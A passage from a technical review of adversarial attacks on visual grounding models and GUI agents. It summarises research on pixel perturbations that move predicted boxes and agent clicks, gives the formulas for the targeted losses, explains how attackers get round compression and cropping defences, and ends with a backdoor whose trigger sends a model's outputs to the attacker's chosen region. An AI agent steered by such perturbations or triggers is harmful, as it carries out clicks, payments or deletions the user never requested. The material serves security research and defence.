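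With the new expressions, LAVT's mean IoU was 5.0 points higher than with the original ones. The share of objects it solved under both descriptions at 0.7 rose by 7.1 points, from 13.8% to 20.8%. The share for which it chose the right object every time rose by 7.6 points, from 26.0% to 33.5%. DETRIS did best with the mixture, which raised the same three measures by 1.8, 2.6 and 4.3 points. These are averages over three training runs.

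Since only the text changed, the gains must come from the expressions. LAVT may have learned to handle ordinals and anchors, but the training and test expressions came from the same process, so it may partly have learned how GPT-5.5 and the annotators phrase things. A test on expressions from another source, such as Ref-Adv (2026), would help to distinguish these possibilities, but the researchers didn't report one. They also didn't retrain SAMTok or any of the other leading systems, which have already seen far more varied text than LAVT.

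## Perturbed photographs that move the predicted box

InstanceBench keeps the photograph the same and changes the description. An attacker can do the opposite, by keeping the description and changing the photograph's pixels so slightly that people are unlikely to notice. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models*, did this to MiniGPT-v2, an open model with 7 billion parameters that writes its boxes as text. (This is a different paper from *ReferFlow* and *RefBench-PRO*, whose first authors are also named Gao.)

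They describe their study as the first to reveal this threat in multimodal language models, and the claim seems right when limited to those models. Earlier attacks had targeted ALBEF, an older model that matches images with text and doesn't write coordinates. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2022) showed ALBEF's attention shifting away from the correct region in RefCOCO+ photographs, and *OT-Attack* (2023) lowered its accuracy on the same dataset. MiniGPT-v2 is now obsolete, so its exact scores are mainly of historical interest.

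### How the pixels change

The perturbation budget was 16/255. Suppose the attacker wants the phrase "the dog" to return a box in the top left corner. On a scale from 0 to 100, that box might be the string "0 0 20 20". The model writes its reply one token (a number or other short piece of text) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The attacker looks for the altered image x̂ that maximises

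log p(b₁ | x̂, t) + log p(b₂ | b₁, x̂, t) + log p(b₃ | b₁, b₂, x̂, t) + …

Here t is the phrase, b₁, b₂ and so on are the tokens of the attacker's string, and every pixel value in x̂ must stay within 16 of its original value. The sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model writes the whole string. If each of the four numbers had a probability of 1%, the whole string would have a probability of one in a hundred million, compared with 66% if each had a probability of 90%.

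The method for finding x̂ is projected gradient descent:

1. Give the model the photograph and the phrase, with the attacker's string as the reply, and calculate the sum.
2. Work backwards through the network to find out, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the sum.
3. Change every value by 1 in the direction that helps.
4. If a value is now more than 16 away from its original, return it to the limit. Then start again from step 1, for 100 rounds in total.

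Each change has a tiny effect, but a 448 by 448 pixel image has about 600,000 colour values, and the attack adjusts all of them towards the same goal. Step 2 requires the model's weights, so this is a white-box attack.

### Three goals

The least demanding goal is to make the model predict a wrong box. Gao and colleagues tried two methods. One reverses the procedure above to make the correct coordinates unlikely. The other doesn't use the phrase or the coordinates, and instead changes the photograph to push the image encoder's output vectors as far as possible from their original values.

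A harder goal is to make the model predict the same box for every phrase. The attacker's target was a box in the top left corner that covered 4% of the image. In a screenshot, this region could be a button.

The third goal is to exchange the boxes among the objects in a photograph. If the photograph shows a dog, a ball and a bench, the attack tries to make the model return the ball's box for "the dog", the bench's box for "the ball", and the dog's box for "the bench". Each answer would still be a tight box around a real object, so a program that reads only the coordinates would have no evidence of an error.

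The table shows results averaged over the validation and test portions of each dataset. The middle columns give accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The last two columns give the share of predicted boxes that matched the attacker's region at the same threshold, before and after the attack.

| Test set | No attack | Image vectors disturbed | Correct coordinates made unlikely | Corner hit | Boxes exchanged |
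|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 85.5% | 28.1% | 43.3% | 0.1 → 62.3% | 6.1 → 29.2% |
| RefCOCO+ | 76.4% | 20.8% | 35.8% | 0.1 → 62.0% | 10.9 → 31.3% |
| RefCOCOg | 81.8% | 19.6% | 37.1% | 0.1 → 60.9% | 10.1 → 29.9% |
| All eight portions | 81.2% | 23.2% | 38.9% | 0.1 → 61.8% | 8.9 → 30.1% |

(The paper gives an average of 33.90% for the attack on the correct coordinates, but its own eight results average 38.90%, so this is probably a typing error.)

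Disturbing the image vectors does more damage than attacking the correct coordinates, although it uses neither the phrase nor the answer. Gao and colleagues suggest that grounding relies heavily on visual input, which this method attacks directly. Attacking the coordinates is also limited because it makes only one exact string unlikely, and the model can still write a slightly different string for almost the same box. If the correct box is "30 20 60 80" and the model writes "31 21 61 81", the IoU is still 0.91 and the answer counts as correct.

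The success rate for the corner stays between 60.8% and 63.9% on all eight portions of the test data, while MiniGPT-v2's normal accuracy on them ranges from 70.3% to 89.4%. The attack's success therefore seems to depend little on how well the model normally handles a set of phrases. The paper doesn't report what happened to the other 38% of boxes. Some may have stayed on the object the user described, and others may have moved to a region that neither the user nor the attacker wanted.

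### Why exchanging boxes is harder

Gao and colleagues suggest that the exchange is harder because the corner region is larger and always in the same place, while the regions in the exchange vary. The size argument is doubtful. A square covering 4% of a 640 by 480 pixel photograph is about 111 pixels across, which is close to the size of the smallest targets in RefCOCO, so most of the boxes in the exchange were probably larger than the corner.

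The fixed position explains the gap better, at least if one altered image has to work for every phrase. Sending every box to the corner only requires the model to ignore the phrase, whereas exchanging the boxes for the dog, the ball and the bench requires it to distinguish the three phrases and give a particular wrong answer to each. If the researchers computed a new image for each phrase, the gap is harder to explain, because the ball's box is then just another string of numbers for the model to output, like the corner.

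The exchange starts at 8.9% rather than zero because its regions contain real objects. Even without an attack, MiniGPT-v2 sometimes picks the wrong object, and sometimes that is the one the attacker would have chosen. Consistent with this explanation, the starting rate is 5.2% on the RefCOCO portion where the model is most accurate (10.6% of answers wrong) and 14.1% on the RefCOCO+ portion where it is least accurate (29.7% wrong). Boxes that overlap heavily, such as those of a person and the bench they are lying on, could also let one correct answer count for both objects. The corner's starting rate is close to zero because almost nothing in these datasets has a box that matches it.

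The attack therefore raises the exchange rate by about 21 points, compared with 62 for the corner. The 30.1% is also a rate per phrase, not per photograph. If the attack succeeded on each phrase independently, all three boxes in the photograph of the dog, ball and bench would change places only 3% of the time.

### Whether one altered image works for every phrase

An attacker who publishes an altered photograph usually can't know what users will ask about it, but this hardly matters if the goal is to make the box wrong. The attack on the image vectors doesn't use a phrase, so the same altered photograph can be used against any phrase. This attack made MiniGPT-v2 fail on at least 71% of the phrases it had previously answered correctly.

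This kind of attack also works on a different grounding system with a much smaller perturbation budget. *VEAttack* (2025) attacked the image encoder of ReCLIP, which uses OpenAI's CLIP model to locate objects. At a budget of 2/255, the attack lowered ReCLIP's already weak accuracy on RefCOCO's validation set from 48.2% to 27.1%.

The evidence for the corner attack is less clear. Gao and colleagues describe it as working "regardless of the input textual prompt", but their formula contains only one phrase, and they don't report testing an image computed for one phrase with a different phrase. An attack computed for one wording can fail with others, even when the desired output stays the same. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a standard attack on InternVL-2.5 produced the attacker's chosen text for 92.8% of the original questions, 34.1% of similar questions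 and 3.5% of unrelated ones. An attack designed to carry over to other questions reached 97.1% on similar questions and 95.7% on unrelated ones.

Those outputs were text answers. A corner attack could also train one image on many phrases. The exchange attack's target output changes with the phrase, so an attacker would also have to anticipate which objects users might name.

### Segmentation models that receive points, boxes or words

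Segmentation models offer a clearer test because many process the image before they use the prompt. SAM, the first of Meta's "Segment Anything" models, computes one set of image vectors and reuses it for every point or box a user supplies. In *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, Croce and Hein (2023) pushed these vectors away from their original values, much as Gao and colleagues later did with MiniGPT-v2.

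They measured the damage on 589 objects in 100 photographs, prompting SAM with a single point inside each object. They also computed one perturbation from 100 other photographs and added it unchanged to all the test images. The table gives the mean IoU between SAM's masks and the correct ones.

| Perturbation budget | Computed for each image | One perturbation for all images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 59.9% |
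| 1/255 | 16.7% | 59.0% |
| 2/255 | 11.6% | 45.1% |
| 4/255 | 9.4% | 20.1% |
| 8/255 | 7.3% | 11.2% |

Changing each colour value by at most 1 on the 0–255 scale is enough to ruin most masks if the attacker computes the change for that specific image. A single perturbation designed to work on every image has almost no effect at that limit, but is nearly as effective as the image-specific one when the limit is 8. The attacker can compute it once and then apply it to any image without further computation.

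Croce and Hein tested the same altered image with different prompts. In their printed examples, even four points inside the object and four outside it generally didn't restore the mask. Box prompts also often failed, except when the box covered the whole image. For text prompts, they attacked SEEM, a segmentation model that accepts object names, and a perturbation of 1/255 again caused visible damage. They reported measurements only for single-point prompts, so the evidence for boxes and text is limited to selected pictures.

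Gao and colleagues tested MiniGPT-v2 only at a budget of 16/255, and a smaller one might also have worked. Comparing that budget with the 1/255 used for SAM therefore doesn't show that SAM is sixteen times more fragile. The scores also measure different things, since every wrong pixel lowers a mask's IoU, while a somewhat displaced box can still pass the 0.5 IoU threshold.

In *One Perturbation is Enough*, Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) attacked models that match images with text by adding the same pixel pattern to every image and replacing one word in the text. Visual grounding is among the tasks they consider.

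Unlike the first SAM, SAM3 takes a noun phrase and outlines every object that matches it. It also has a detector that judges whether the named thing is in the image. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (September 2026), Zhou, Hu and colleagues aimed a single perturbation at this detector, with a budget of 10/255. Unlike Croce and Hein, they used prompts to compute the attack. For each object they tried several phrases, points and boxes, selected the ones SAM3 responded to most strongly, and lowered its response to all three prompt types together.

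The table gives SAM3's mean IoU before and after the attack. The figures for points and boxes are averages over three datasets that were not used to compute the perturbation.

| Prompt | Video | Separate frames |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 68.5 → 0.0% | 87.5 → 0.1% |
| Point | 74.7 → 7.5% | 73.8 → 0.4% |
| Box | 83.9 → 35.3% | 87.6 → 5.4% |

Across SAM3 and two variants, the average for text prompts on video falls from 70.2% to 4.6%. Text appears to be the easiest prompt to defeat, but Zhou and colleagues tested it only on SA-CO, the dataset they used to compute the perturbation. They tested points and boxes on other datasets, so only those two are directly comparable. Boxes are clearly harder to attack than points, even though the researchers gave boxes five times the weight in part of the calculation. This is plausible because a box gives the model the object's location and rough size, so the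 model has less to infer from the damaged image.

Both attacks are designed to stop the model from outlining the object, and neither moves the mask to a region the attacker chooses. They therefore answer the question about phrases only for attacks meant to make the output wrong. The main evidence for attacks that target a chosen region is still the corner and exchange results on MiniGPT-v2.

### Patches that hide a person from current models

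Nobody seems to have repeated the corner or exchange attacks on a current multimodal model. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) uses the same 16/255 budget on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but its perturbations are meant to change captions, not boxes.

The closest recent test, in Liang, Luo and Yuan's *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), used a visible patch instead of faint changes across the image. The patch is a square in the middle of a person's body, with sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's box, about the size of a large print on a shirt. The attacker can choose almost any colours within the square. For each model, the researchers computed a single patch to hide people in many different photographs, then tested it on 331 new photographs with one person in each.

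A patch can also cause a failure just by covering part of the person. To rule this out, Liang and colleagues counted only photographs in which the model still found the person when a plain grey square of the same size replaced the patch. For each model, the table shows the share of these photographs on which the trained patch made it fail, and how it failed.

| Model | All failures | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
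|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (Base) | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0% | 1.0% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2% | 53.4% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1% | 0% | 1.5% | 18.7% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3% | 0% | 5.2% | 9.1% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% |

The type of failure depends largely on how a model writes its boxes. InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 begin each box with a special token. The patch makes that token unlikely, so they return nothing. The last three models write coordinates as ordinary text and nearly always return a box, but a program can't easily tell a wrong box from a correct one.

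Qwen3-VL-2B's low failure rate, 20.1% of the photographs, is not enough to show that the model is robust. The attack was designed to suppress a box, which suits models with an opening token much better. An attack that made the model more likely to output coordinates chosen by the attacker, as in the MiniGPT-v2 study, might do better against models that write coordinates as text. The "elsewhere" category also covers a wide range of errors, from a box on an empty wall to one that covers much of the person but has an IoU just below 0.5. At an IoU threshold of 0.9, Qwen3-VL-2B's failure rate is 95.6%, so the patch often shifts the box a little even when the model passes at 0.5.

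The kind of failure can vary with the scene. The researchers also tested the patches on street photographs taken from a moving car, none of which they had used to compute the patches. On these, InternVL3-2B returned no box only 4.6% of the time but put its box elsewhere 29.5% of the time. Qwen3-VL-2B failed 39.7% of the time.

The failure rate also depends on the wording of the request. Liang and colleagues computed each patch with one prompt and then tested it with others that also asked for the person. InternVL3-2B's failure rate fell from 57.7% to between 28.0% and 45.9%, but MiniCPM-V 4.6's rose from 9.2% to between 19.7% and 42.7%. None of these tests shows whether a patch on a dog would affect requests for the ball.

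The word "physical" in the paper's title refers to the patches' intended use. The researchers pasted the patches into digital photographs and never printed one, so it is unclear how well they would work on a creased shirt or after a camera's processing.

### Attackers without the weights, and defences

The MiniGPT-v2 study covers one 7B model, gives the attacker full access to the model's weights, and doesn't test any defence, so the risk to systems in use is hard to judge from it. An attacker without the weights would need another route, such as an altered image that transfers from a similar model or a trigger planted during training, as in *IAG* (2025).

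*CoDefend* (2025) describes the two main kinds of defence against altered images. Adversarial training adds perturbed images to the training data, but it takes a lot of computation and often protects only against attacks similar to those used in training. Purification cleans an image before the model receives it, so the model does not need retraining.

Retraining the image encoder seems the most relevant defense for grounding, since the attack that most reduces MiniGPT-v2's accuracy works by disturbing the encoder's output. *Robust CLIP* (2024) fine-tunes the encoder to resist perturbations while keeping its vectors for ordinary images close to the originals. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that a LLaVA model with an ordinary CLIP encoder fails almost completely under perturbations of 8/255. With that paper's retrained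 encoder, question-answering accuracy under attack is on average 1.4 percentage points higher than with the encoder from *Robust CLIP*.

These two sets of results cover captions, question answering and classification, but not boxes. To write "a dog on a bench", a model needs to recognise both objects, but it can badly misjudge their edges and still write the same caption. A defence could therefore restore the caption and leave the box in the wrong place.

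Some evidence on defences comes from segmentation. Zhou and colleagues applied spatter and colour saturation to attacked images to try to disrupt the perturbation. At the strongest settings, SAM3's mean IoU on unattacked images fell from about 70% to 40%, while on attacked images it stayed below 15%. Removing up to 60% of the model's weights didn't help either, and it left the model almost useless on ordinary images. Neither method was likely to be a strong defence, so their failure is weak evidence about better ones.

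Cropping had more effect in Croce and Hein's tests. SAM has an optional mode that segments several crops of an image and combines the results. In their examples, this mode recovered several objects, especially small ones, in images where the standard mode had failed. They suggest that the part of the perturbation inside a crop may not be enough to distort the vectors. But when they recomputed the attack using random crops, it damaged the masks in both modes.

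## Perturbed screenshots that move an agent's click

The attacks on MiniGPT-v2 moved bounding boxes on photographs, where a person might notice the error before it had any effect. A computer-use agent acts on its own answers. It takes a screenshot, a multimodal model writes the coordinates of the next button or field, and the computer clicks there. A misplaced click can send a payment or delete a file, and running the model again won't undo the action.

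Wang, Sikka and colleagues point out in *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) that errors also accumulate over a task, because each action depends on finding the right element. If its errors were independent, an agent that clicks correctly 95% of the time would complete 20 clicks without a mistake only 36% of the time.

A click is correct if it lands anywhere inside the element's rectangle, regardless of the predicted box's IoU. A very loose box still works if its centre is on the right button, but a tight box around the neighbouring button fails.

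### Noise, low resolution and browser zoom

*On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2025) tests three open models, SeeClick, OS-Atlas and UGround, each with about 7 billion parameters. It uses ScreenSpot-v2, a set of 1,272 tasks. Each task pairs a screenshot from a phone, desktop program or web page with an instruction to find one element.

Random noise, blur, and changes of colour or contrast, which might occur without an attacker, reduced accuracy by at most 5.27% (for OS-Atlas with blur). Low resolution reduced it much more. When the researchers limited screenshots to about 200,000 pixels, the area of a 448 by 448 image, UGround's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 70.2% and OS-Atlas's from 82.3% to 44.9%. A full 1920 by 1080 screenshot has about ten times as many pixels, so at this limit an icon 24 pixels wide shrinks to 7 or 8.

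Changing the instruction can reduce accuracy more than changing the picture. Wang and colleagues took 390 steps from web tasks and varied the page and the wording separately, testing three 7B models derived from Qwen2.5-VL. Setting the browser zoom to 70% lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points. Identifying the element by a neighbour ("the button above 'Email'") instead of by its own label lowered it by 27 to 56 points. UI-TARS-1.5, which scores 89.7% on ScreenSpot-v2, located only 35.0% of the elements described this way. The new wording adds a spatial relation and also removes a label that the model could have looked for on the screen, so either change could have caused the drop.

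Models return the anchor instead of the target on screenshots as well as photographs. In an example from *GUI-Primitives* (2026), the instruction refers to the element above "replace", but Claude Opus 4.7 clicks the "replace" button itself.

### The first attacks on screenshots

Zhao and colleagues then attacked the three models with a perturbation budget of 16/255, adjusting the pixels step by step as in the MiniGPT-v2 study. Their untargeted attack disturbed the image encoder's vectors. Their targeted attack raised the probability that the model would output a string of coordinates in the top left corner. The target region covered 0.04% of the screen, or about 38 by 22 pixels on a 1920 by 1080 display, a hundredth of the share used against MiniGPT-v2.

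In the table, "clicks lost" is the share of a model's normal successes that the untargeted attack removed, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 40% would count as 50%. The last three columns show the share of clicks that landed in the attacker's region. All figures weight text elements and icons equally.

| Model and resolution | Accuracy, no attack | Clicks lost, mobile | Clicks lost, desktop | Clicks lost, web | Region hit, mobile | Region hit, desktop | Region hit, web |
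|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, high | 82.3% | 48.0% | 68.5% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| UGround, high | 86.8% | 33.3% | 55.9% | 34.8% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 4.9% |
| OS-Atlas, low | 44.9% | 50.2% | 64.6% | 75.3% | 3.2% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| UGround, low | 70.2% | 57.3% | 78.2% | 77.2% | 10.3% | 34.5% | 25.1% |
| SeeClick, low | 52.1% | 70.4% | 79.9% | 67.9% | 44.5% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

The untargeted attack works on every model and platform. It is generally weakest on mobile screens, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to simpler layouts. Low resolution reduces accuracy even without an attack, and it also makes most of the attacks stronger.

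The targeted attack succeeds consistently only against SeeClick, which builds on an older Qwen model than UGround and OS-Atlas do. With high-resolution screenshots, it moves the click into the target region in 9.9% of cases for UGround and 0.4% for OS-Atlas. Zhao and colleagues suggest that OS-Atlas is harder to steer because it outputs a whole box, whose centre becomes the click, while UGround outputs a single point. A stronger method from 2026 shows that much of the newer models' apparent resistance came from how this attack measured its progress.

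### Why the hundreds digit matters most

OS-Atlas and UGround write coordinates one digit at a time on a scale from 0 to 1000. If the correct horizontal coordinate is 523, writing 524 moves the click by 1 unit, or about 2 pixels on a screen 1,920 pixels wide. Writing 623 also gets only one digit wrong, but it moves the click by 100 units, or 192 pixels, which is probably far enough to land on something else. *MedSPOT* (2026), a benchmark built on clinical software, lists digit-by-digit writing as one reason small errors in the text become large errors on the screen.

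In *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) provide independent evidence from models that nobody was attacking. They tested whether a model's uncertainty about each digit of its click coordinates predicted a wrong click. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong click shows more uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 means the uncertainty has no predictive value. AUROC averaged 0.82 for the hundreds digit, 0.77 for the tens and 0.65 for the ones.

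In one correct click, the model's probabilities are spread almost evenly over the possible ones digits of a coordinate, but the hundreds digit is nearly certain. In a wrong click by the same model, the pattern is reversed. A score that averages uncertainty over all the digits ranks the correct click as less reliable than the wrong one.

The lower digits still matter when the hundreds digits are right. For EvoCUA-8B, one of the models in the study, the tens digit was the best predictor when the click and the centre of the element shared hundreds digits.

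Place values matter only for models that write coordinates as separate digits. *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,000 special tokens, one for each coordinate value, so that "523" is a single token with no hundreds digit to attack. The report describes this approach as less practical for high-resolution screens.

### Why an average is not a choice

In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) designed two white-box attacks around these place values. To adjust an image gradually, an attacker needs a measure that changes smoothly with the pixels. The digit the model writes is unsuitable because it stays the same until another digit becomes more probable, then changes abruptly.

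One smooth alternative is the average digit. If the model assigns probability p(v) to each digit v from 0 to 9, the average is

0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

The attack multiplies the averages by 100, 10 and 1 and adds the results to get an average coordinate. The average horizontal and vertical coordinates give an average click. To make the agent miss, the attack pushes this average click as far as it can from the centre of the correct element.

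The same measure is misleading if the attacker wants a particular digit. Suppose the attacker needs a 5 in the hundreds place, and the model gives 1 a probability of 0.48, 8 a probability of 0.16, and 9 a probability of 0.36. The average is

1 × 0.48 + 8 × 0.16 + 9 × 0.36 = 5

The model writes the most probable digit, which is 1, and gives 5 no probability. The coordinate is therefore about 400 units from the attacker's region, even though the attack is a complete success by this measure.

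This problem is smaller when the goal is to make the click miss. Many mixtures of digits average 5, but the average can only get close to 9 if the model puts nearly all the probability on 9. Pushing the average to an extreme therefore tends to concentrate the probability on a wrong digit, which the model then outputs. The method can still fail if the push stops too early. For example, with a probability of 0.6 on the correct digit 1 and 0.4 on 9, the average has moved to 4.2, but the model still outputs 1.

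For the targeted attack, Ran and Zhao instead raise the probability of each digit in the attacker's coordinates. They minimise

−(sum of a × log p(attacker's digit)) / (sum of a)

where a is 100, 10 or 1 according to the digit's place. In a three-digit coordinate, the hundreds digit gets 90% of the weight, the tens digit 9% and the ones digit less than 1%. In the example above, p(5) is zero, so this measure would report the worst possible result instead of a perfect one.

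### Results on ScreenSpot-v2

Ran and Zhao tested these measures with a budget of 16/255 and 100 rounds of adjustment. They counted only tasks that the model solved on the original screenshot. For the targeted attack, the attacker's region was another element picked at random from the same screen, and the click had to land inside it.

| What the attack changes | Misses, OS-Atlas | Misses, UGround | Region hit, OS-Atlas | Region hit, UGround |
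|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image vectors | 58.5% | 42.2% | – | – |
| Probability of the answer as ordinary text | 37.9% | 27.1% | 13.1% | 15.6% |
| Average click | 75.1% | 72.9% | 15.7% | 27.6% |
| Digit probabilities, equal weights | 43.9% | 27.0% | 35.2% | 50.7% |
| Digit probabilities, weighted by place | 62.7% | 53.9% | 44.9% | 62.7% |

The average click is the best measure for causing a miss but one of the worst for reaching a chosen region, which is consistent with the example with the digit 5. Weighting the digits by place raises the targeted rate by 10 points for OS-Atlas and 12 for UGround. It does this by giving up accuracy on digits that hardly move the click. On UGround, the average probability of the attacker's hundreds digit rises from 0.69 to 0.85, while that of the ones digit falls from 0.53 to 0.30.

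Zhao and colleagues had earlier used the same attack on image vectors and reported losses of 59.0% for OS-Atlas and 41.3% for UGround, within a point of the new figures. The targeted results are harder to compare, because Ran and Zhao aimed at visible elements rather than a fixed corner that may be blank. The median element covered 0.8% of the screen, twenty times the size of the corner. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference in targeted results, though, because their attack reached the smallest quarter of the elements about as often as the others.

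Mobile screens again had the lowest miss rates, about 64% for both models, compared with 78% to 85% on desktop and web. One reason may be that mobile elements are larger, so a click has to move further to leave them. The median element the researchers picked covered 1.4% of the screen on mobile, 0.7% on desktop and 0.4% on the web. The targeted rate on mobile was the lowest of the three platforms for OS-Atlas (37.3%) but the highest for UGround (66.8%).

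Under both MissClick attacks, every answer was a valid set of coordinates, so an agent would have carried out the click. In one example from the paper, the instruction is about the quantity field of a web shop, but the altered screenshot moves UGround's click to the checkout button.

Smaller changes also move the click. On subsets of 300 tasks, a budget of 4/255 made the click miss in 55% of cases for OS-Atlas and 54% for UGround. It sent the click to the attacker's region in 25% of cases for OS-Atlas and 35% for UGround. These targeted rates are still higher than the ordinary text attack's on the same tasks with four times the budget.

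Many targeted attacks probably fail because the pixels are adjusted under different conditions from the test. During adjustment, the attack measures the probability of each digit of the attacker's coordinates with all the earlier digits supplied. In the test, the model must generate every digit itself, and an early error changes the context for the rest. OS-Atlas preferred the attacker's hundreds digit 96% of the time when given the earlier digits, but wrote it only 58% of the time on its own. For UGround, the figures are 90% and 77%. OS-Atlas writes four numbers and UGround two, so OS-Atlas has more opportunities to make an early error.

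When the attack failed, the click usually landed far from the attacker's region. Half of these clicks were at least 0.49 of a screen from the region's centre, slightly more than the typical distance between the region and the correct element, so many may have stayed close to the correct element.

### What the attacker has to know and control

Both attacks require access to the model's weights. When Ran and Zhao gave UGround the screenshots they had altered for OS-Atlas, only 3.4% of clicks landed in the attacker's region. In the other direction, 8.7% did. Both models are built on Qwen2-VL, so the rate might be even lower for an unrelated model.

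Attacks that make a click miss transfer better between models, and an older method can do better than the new one. Screenshots altered for UGround with the new average-click attack made OS-Atlas miss 38.6% of the time. With the older attack on image vectors, OS-Atlas missed 54.7% of the time, almost as often as when the researchers computed that attack for OS-Atlas directly. This may be because the two models kept similar image encoders from their common ancestor. Screenshots altered for OS-Atlas made UGround miss only 17.0% of the time with the average-click attack and 14.2% with the attack on image vectors.

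Many companies adapt open models for their own agents, so an attacker can develop an attack on a model similar to the deployed one. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) built a mock web shop with five products and altered one product's picture by at most 8/255. The change drew the model's attention to that picture wherever it appeared on the page. Agents then chose the product 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 20% when the picture was unaltered. The attack also worked on fine-tuned versions of the models used to compute it. This failure differs from the one in *MissClick* because the attack changes which product the agent prefers, and the agent can still click accurately on that product.

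The web shop attack also requires control that an attacker is more likely to have. Ran and Zhao change pixels across the whole screenshot, including parts that the browser or the operating system draws, but a seller or advertiser can usually change only one picture on a page. The *MissClick* calculation also uses one particular instruction and screenshot, so the attacker would need to know in advance what the user will request and what else will be on the screen. Ran and Zhao don't report whether an altered screenshot still moves the click when the instruction changes.

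The experiments cover two models of about 7 billion parameters on one dataset, so they don't show how well the attacks would work on the larger models that run commercial agents, whose weights are mostly private.

### Compression and blur as defences

A perturbation depends on fine patterns in the pixel values, which ordinary image processing can destroy. Ran and Zhao applied either JPEG compression at quality 75 or a slight blur to the finished screenshots before the model received them.

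| Processing | Normal accuracy, OS-Atlas | Normal accuracy, UGround | Misses, OS-Atlas | Misses, UGround | Region hit, OS-Atlas | Region hit, UGround |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 88.3% | 75.1% | 72.9% | 44.9% | 62.7% |
| Compression | 79.3% | 87.5% | 19.6% | 16.8% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Blur | 80.8% | 87.7% | 20.9% | 13.1% | 3.1% | 2.3% |

Either step removes between 90% and 96% of the targeted successes. Normal accuracy drops by less than a point for UGround but by 3 to 5 points for OS-Atlas. Compression alone makes OS-Atlas fail on at least 6% of the tasks it would otherwise solve, so the attack can't account for all of the remaining misses (19.6%).

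However, the attack in this test did not take the processing into account. The 100 rounds of adjustment produced an image that worked when the model received exactly those pixels, and the researchers then changed the pixels. The test shows that this perturbation is fragile, but an attacker who expects compression could look for a sturdier one by compressing the image in every round and keeping only the changes that still work.

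Blur is easy to include because each output pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours, so the attacker can calculate exactly how a change affects the result. Compression is harder because it rounds values, and a small change before rounding often has no effect afterwards. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) worked around this in attacks on image classifiers. The attack compresses the image as usual before passing it to the model, but calculates how to change the pixels as if compression had left the image unchanged. This approximation was good enough to defeat compression as a defence.

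Choosing the compression level at random doesn't necessarily stop an attack. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) describes how to attack a defence that mixes several levels. The attacker compresses the image at quality settings of 20, 40, 60 and 80, averages the model's outputs, and looks for a change that works across all four. Croce and Hein's attack on SAM likewise became effective against cropping once they included random crops when computing the perturbation.

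These precedents don't establish how often an adapted *MissClick* attack would succeed. A change that must survive compression has fewer patterns available within the same budget, so the success rate might not return to 45% or 63%. Ran and Zhao state that their results apply only to attacks that don't anticipate the processing. So 2% to 5% is a reasonable estimate for an attacker unaware of the defence, and a minimum for one who knows about it.

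Another possible defence is to stop the agent when the model is unsure. The digit-based confidence score from Li and colleagues works well on UGround without an attack, with an AUROC of 0.90. But the targeted attack makes the hundreds digits of the attacker's coordinates highly probable, so a redirected click could also receive a high confidence score. Neither study tested the score under this attack.

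### Robots that reach for the wrong object

A robot can also act on a wrong interpretation when only the instruction changes. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, tested this with a set of attacks called VLA-Fool. The simulated robot used OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. In one task, the robot normally takes a black bowl from a drawer and puts it on a plate. When the researchers replaced "the black bowl" with "the one", the arm moved towards the drawer but grasped the wrong object or moved unsteadily. Replacing object names with vague words led to failure in 50% to 88% of trials, depending on the group of tasks. The results table doesn't include a failure rate for the original instructions, so it is unclear how many of these failures the wording caused. A person might also have had to ask which object "the one" meant.

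Rewording an instruction can cause failures even when the meaning stays the same. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports failures in three robot models after rewordings such as changing "put the bowl on the stove" to "set the bowl down onto the stovetop".

A robot can also locate the named object and still reach somewhere else. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) swapped the requested object with another one in simulated scenes and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six models went almost exclusively to where the object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. Its internal attention to the object's name followed the object to its new position, but the arm usually went to the old one.

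To find out why, the researchers separately blocked two routes by which the instruction can influence the arm. By a stricter count, the arm had reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts before this change. It never did so when the image-processing part of the model couldn't read the instruction, but it succeeded 64 times when the movement-generating part couldn't read the instruction directly. The model was therefore using what it saw, but the instruction also triggered a familiar movement that often overrode this visual information. Strengthening the first route and suppressing the second raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8% on a larger set of relocated objects, without retraining.

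## Hidden triggers planted during training

In a backdoor attack, the attacker first changes the model itself, whereas the attackers of MiniGPT-v2, OS-Atlas and UGround worked with a finished model and could change only the image. *IAG*, posted in August 2025 and published at CVPR 2026, describes a backdoor for multimodal models that output bounding boxes. The attacker fine-tunes an open model on partly altered data and publishes the result. The model answers normally unless the image contains the trigger, in which case it tends to return the region the attacker chose, whatever the user asked for. In one example from the paper, the user asks for the "X" on a screen and the model returns the "send" button.

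### A second expression hidden in the pixels

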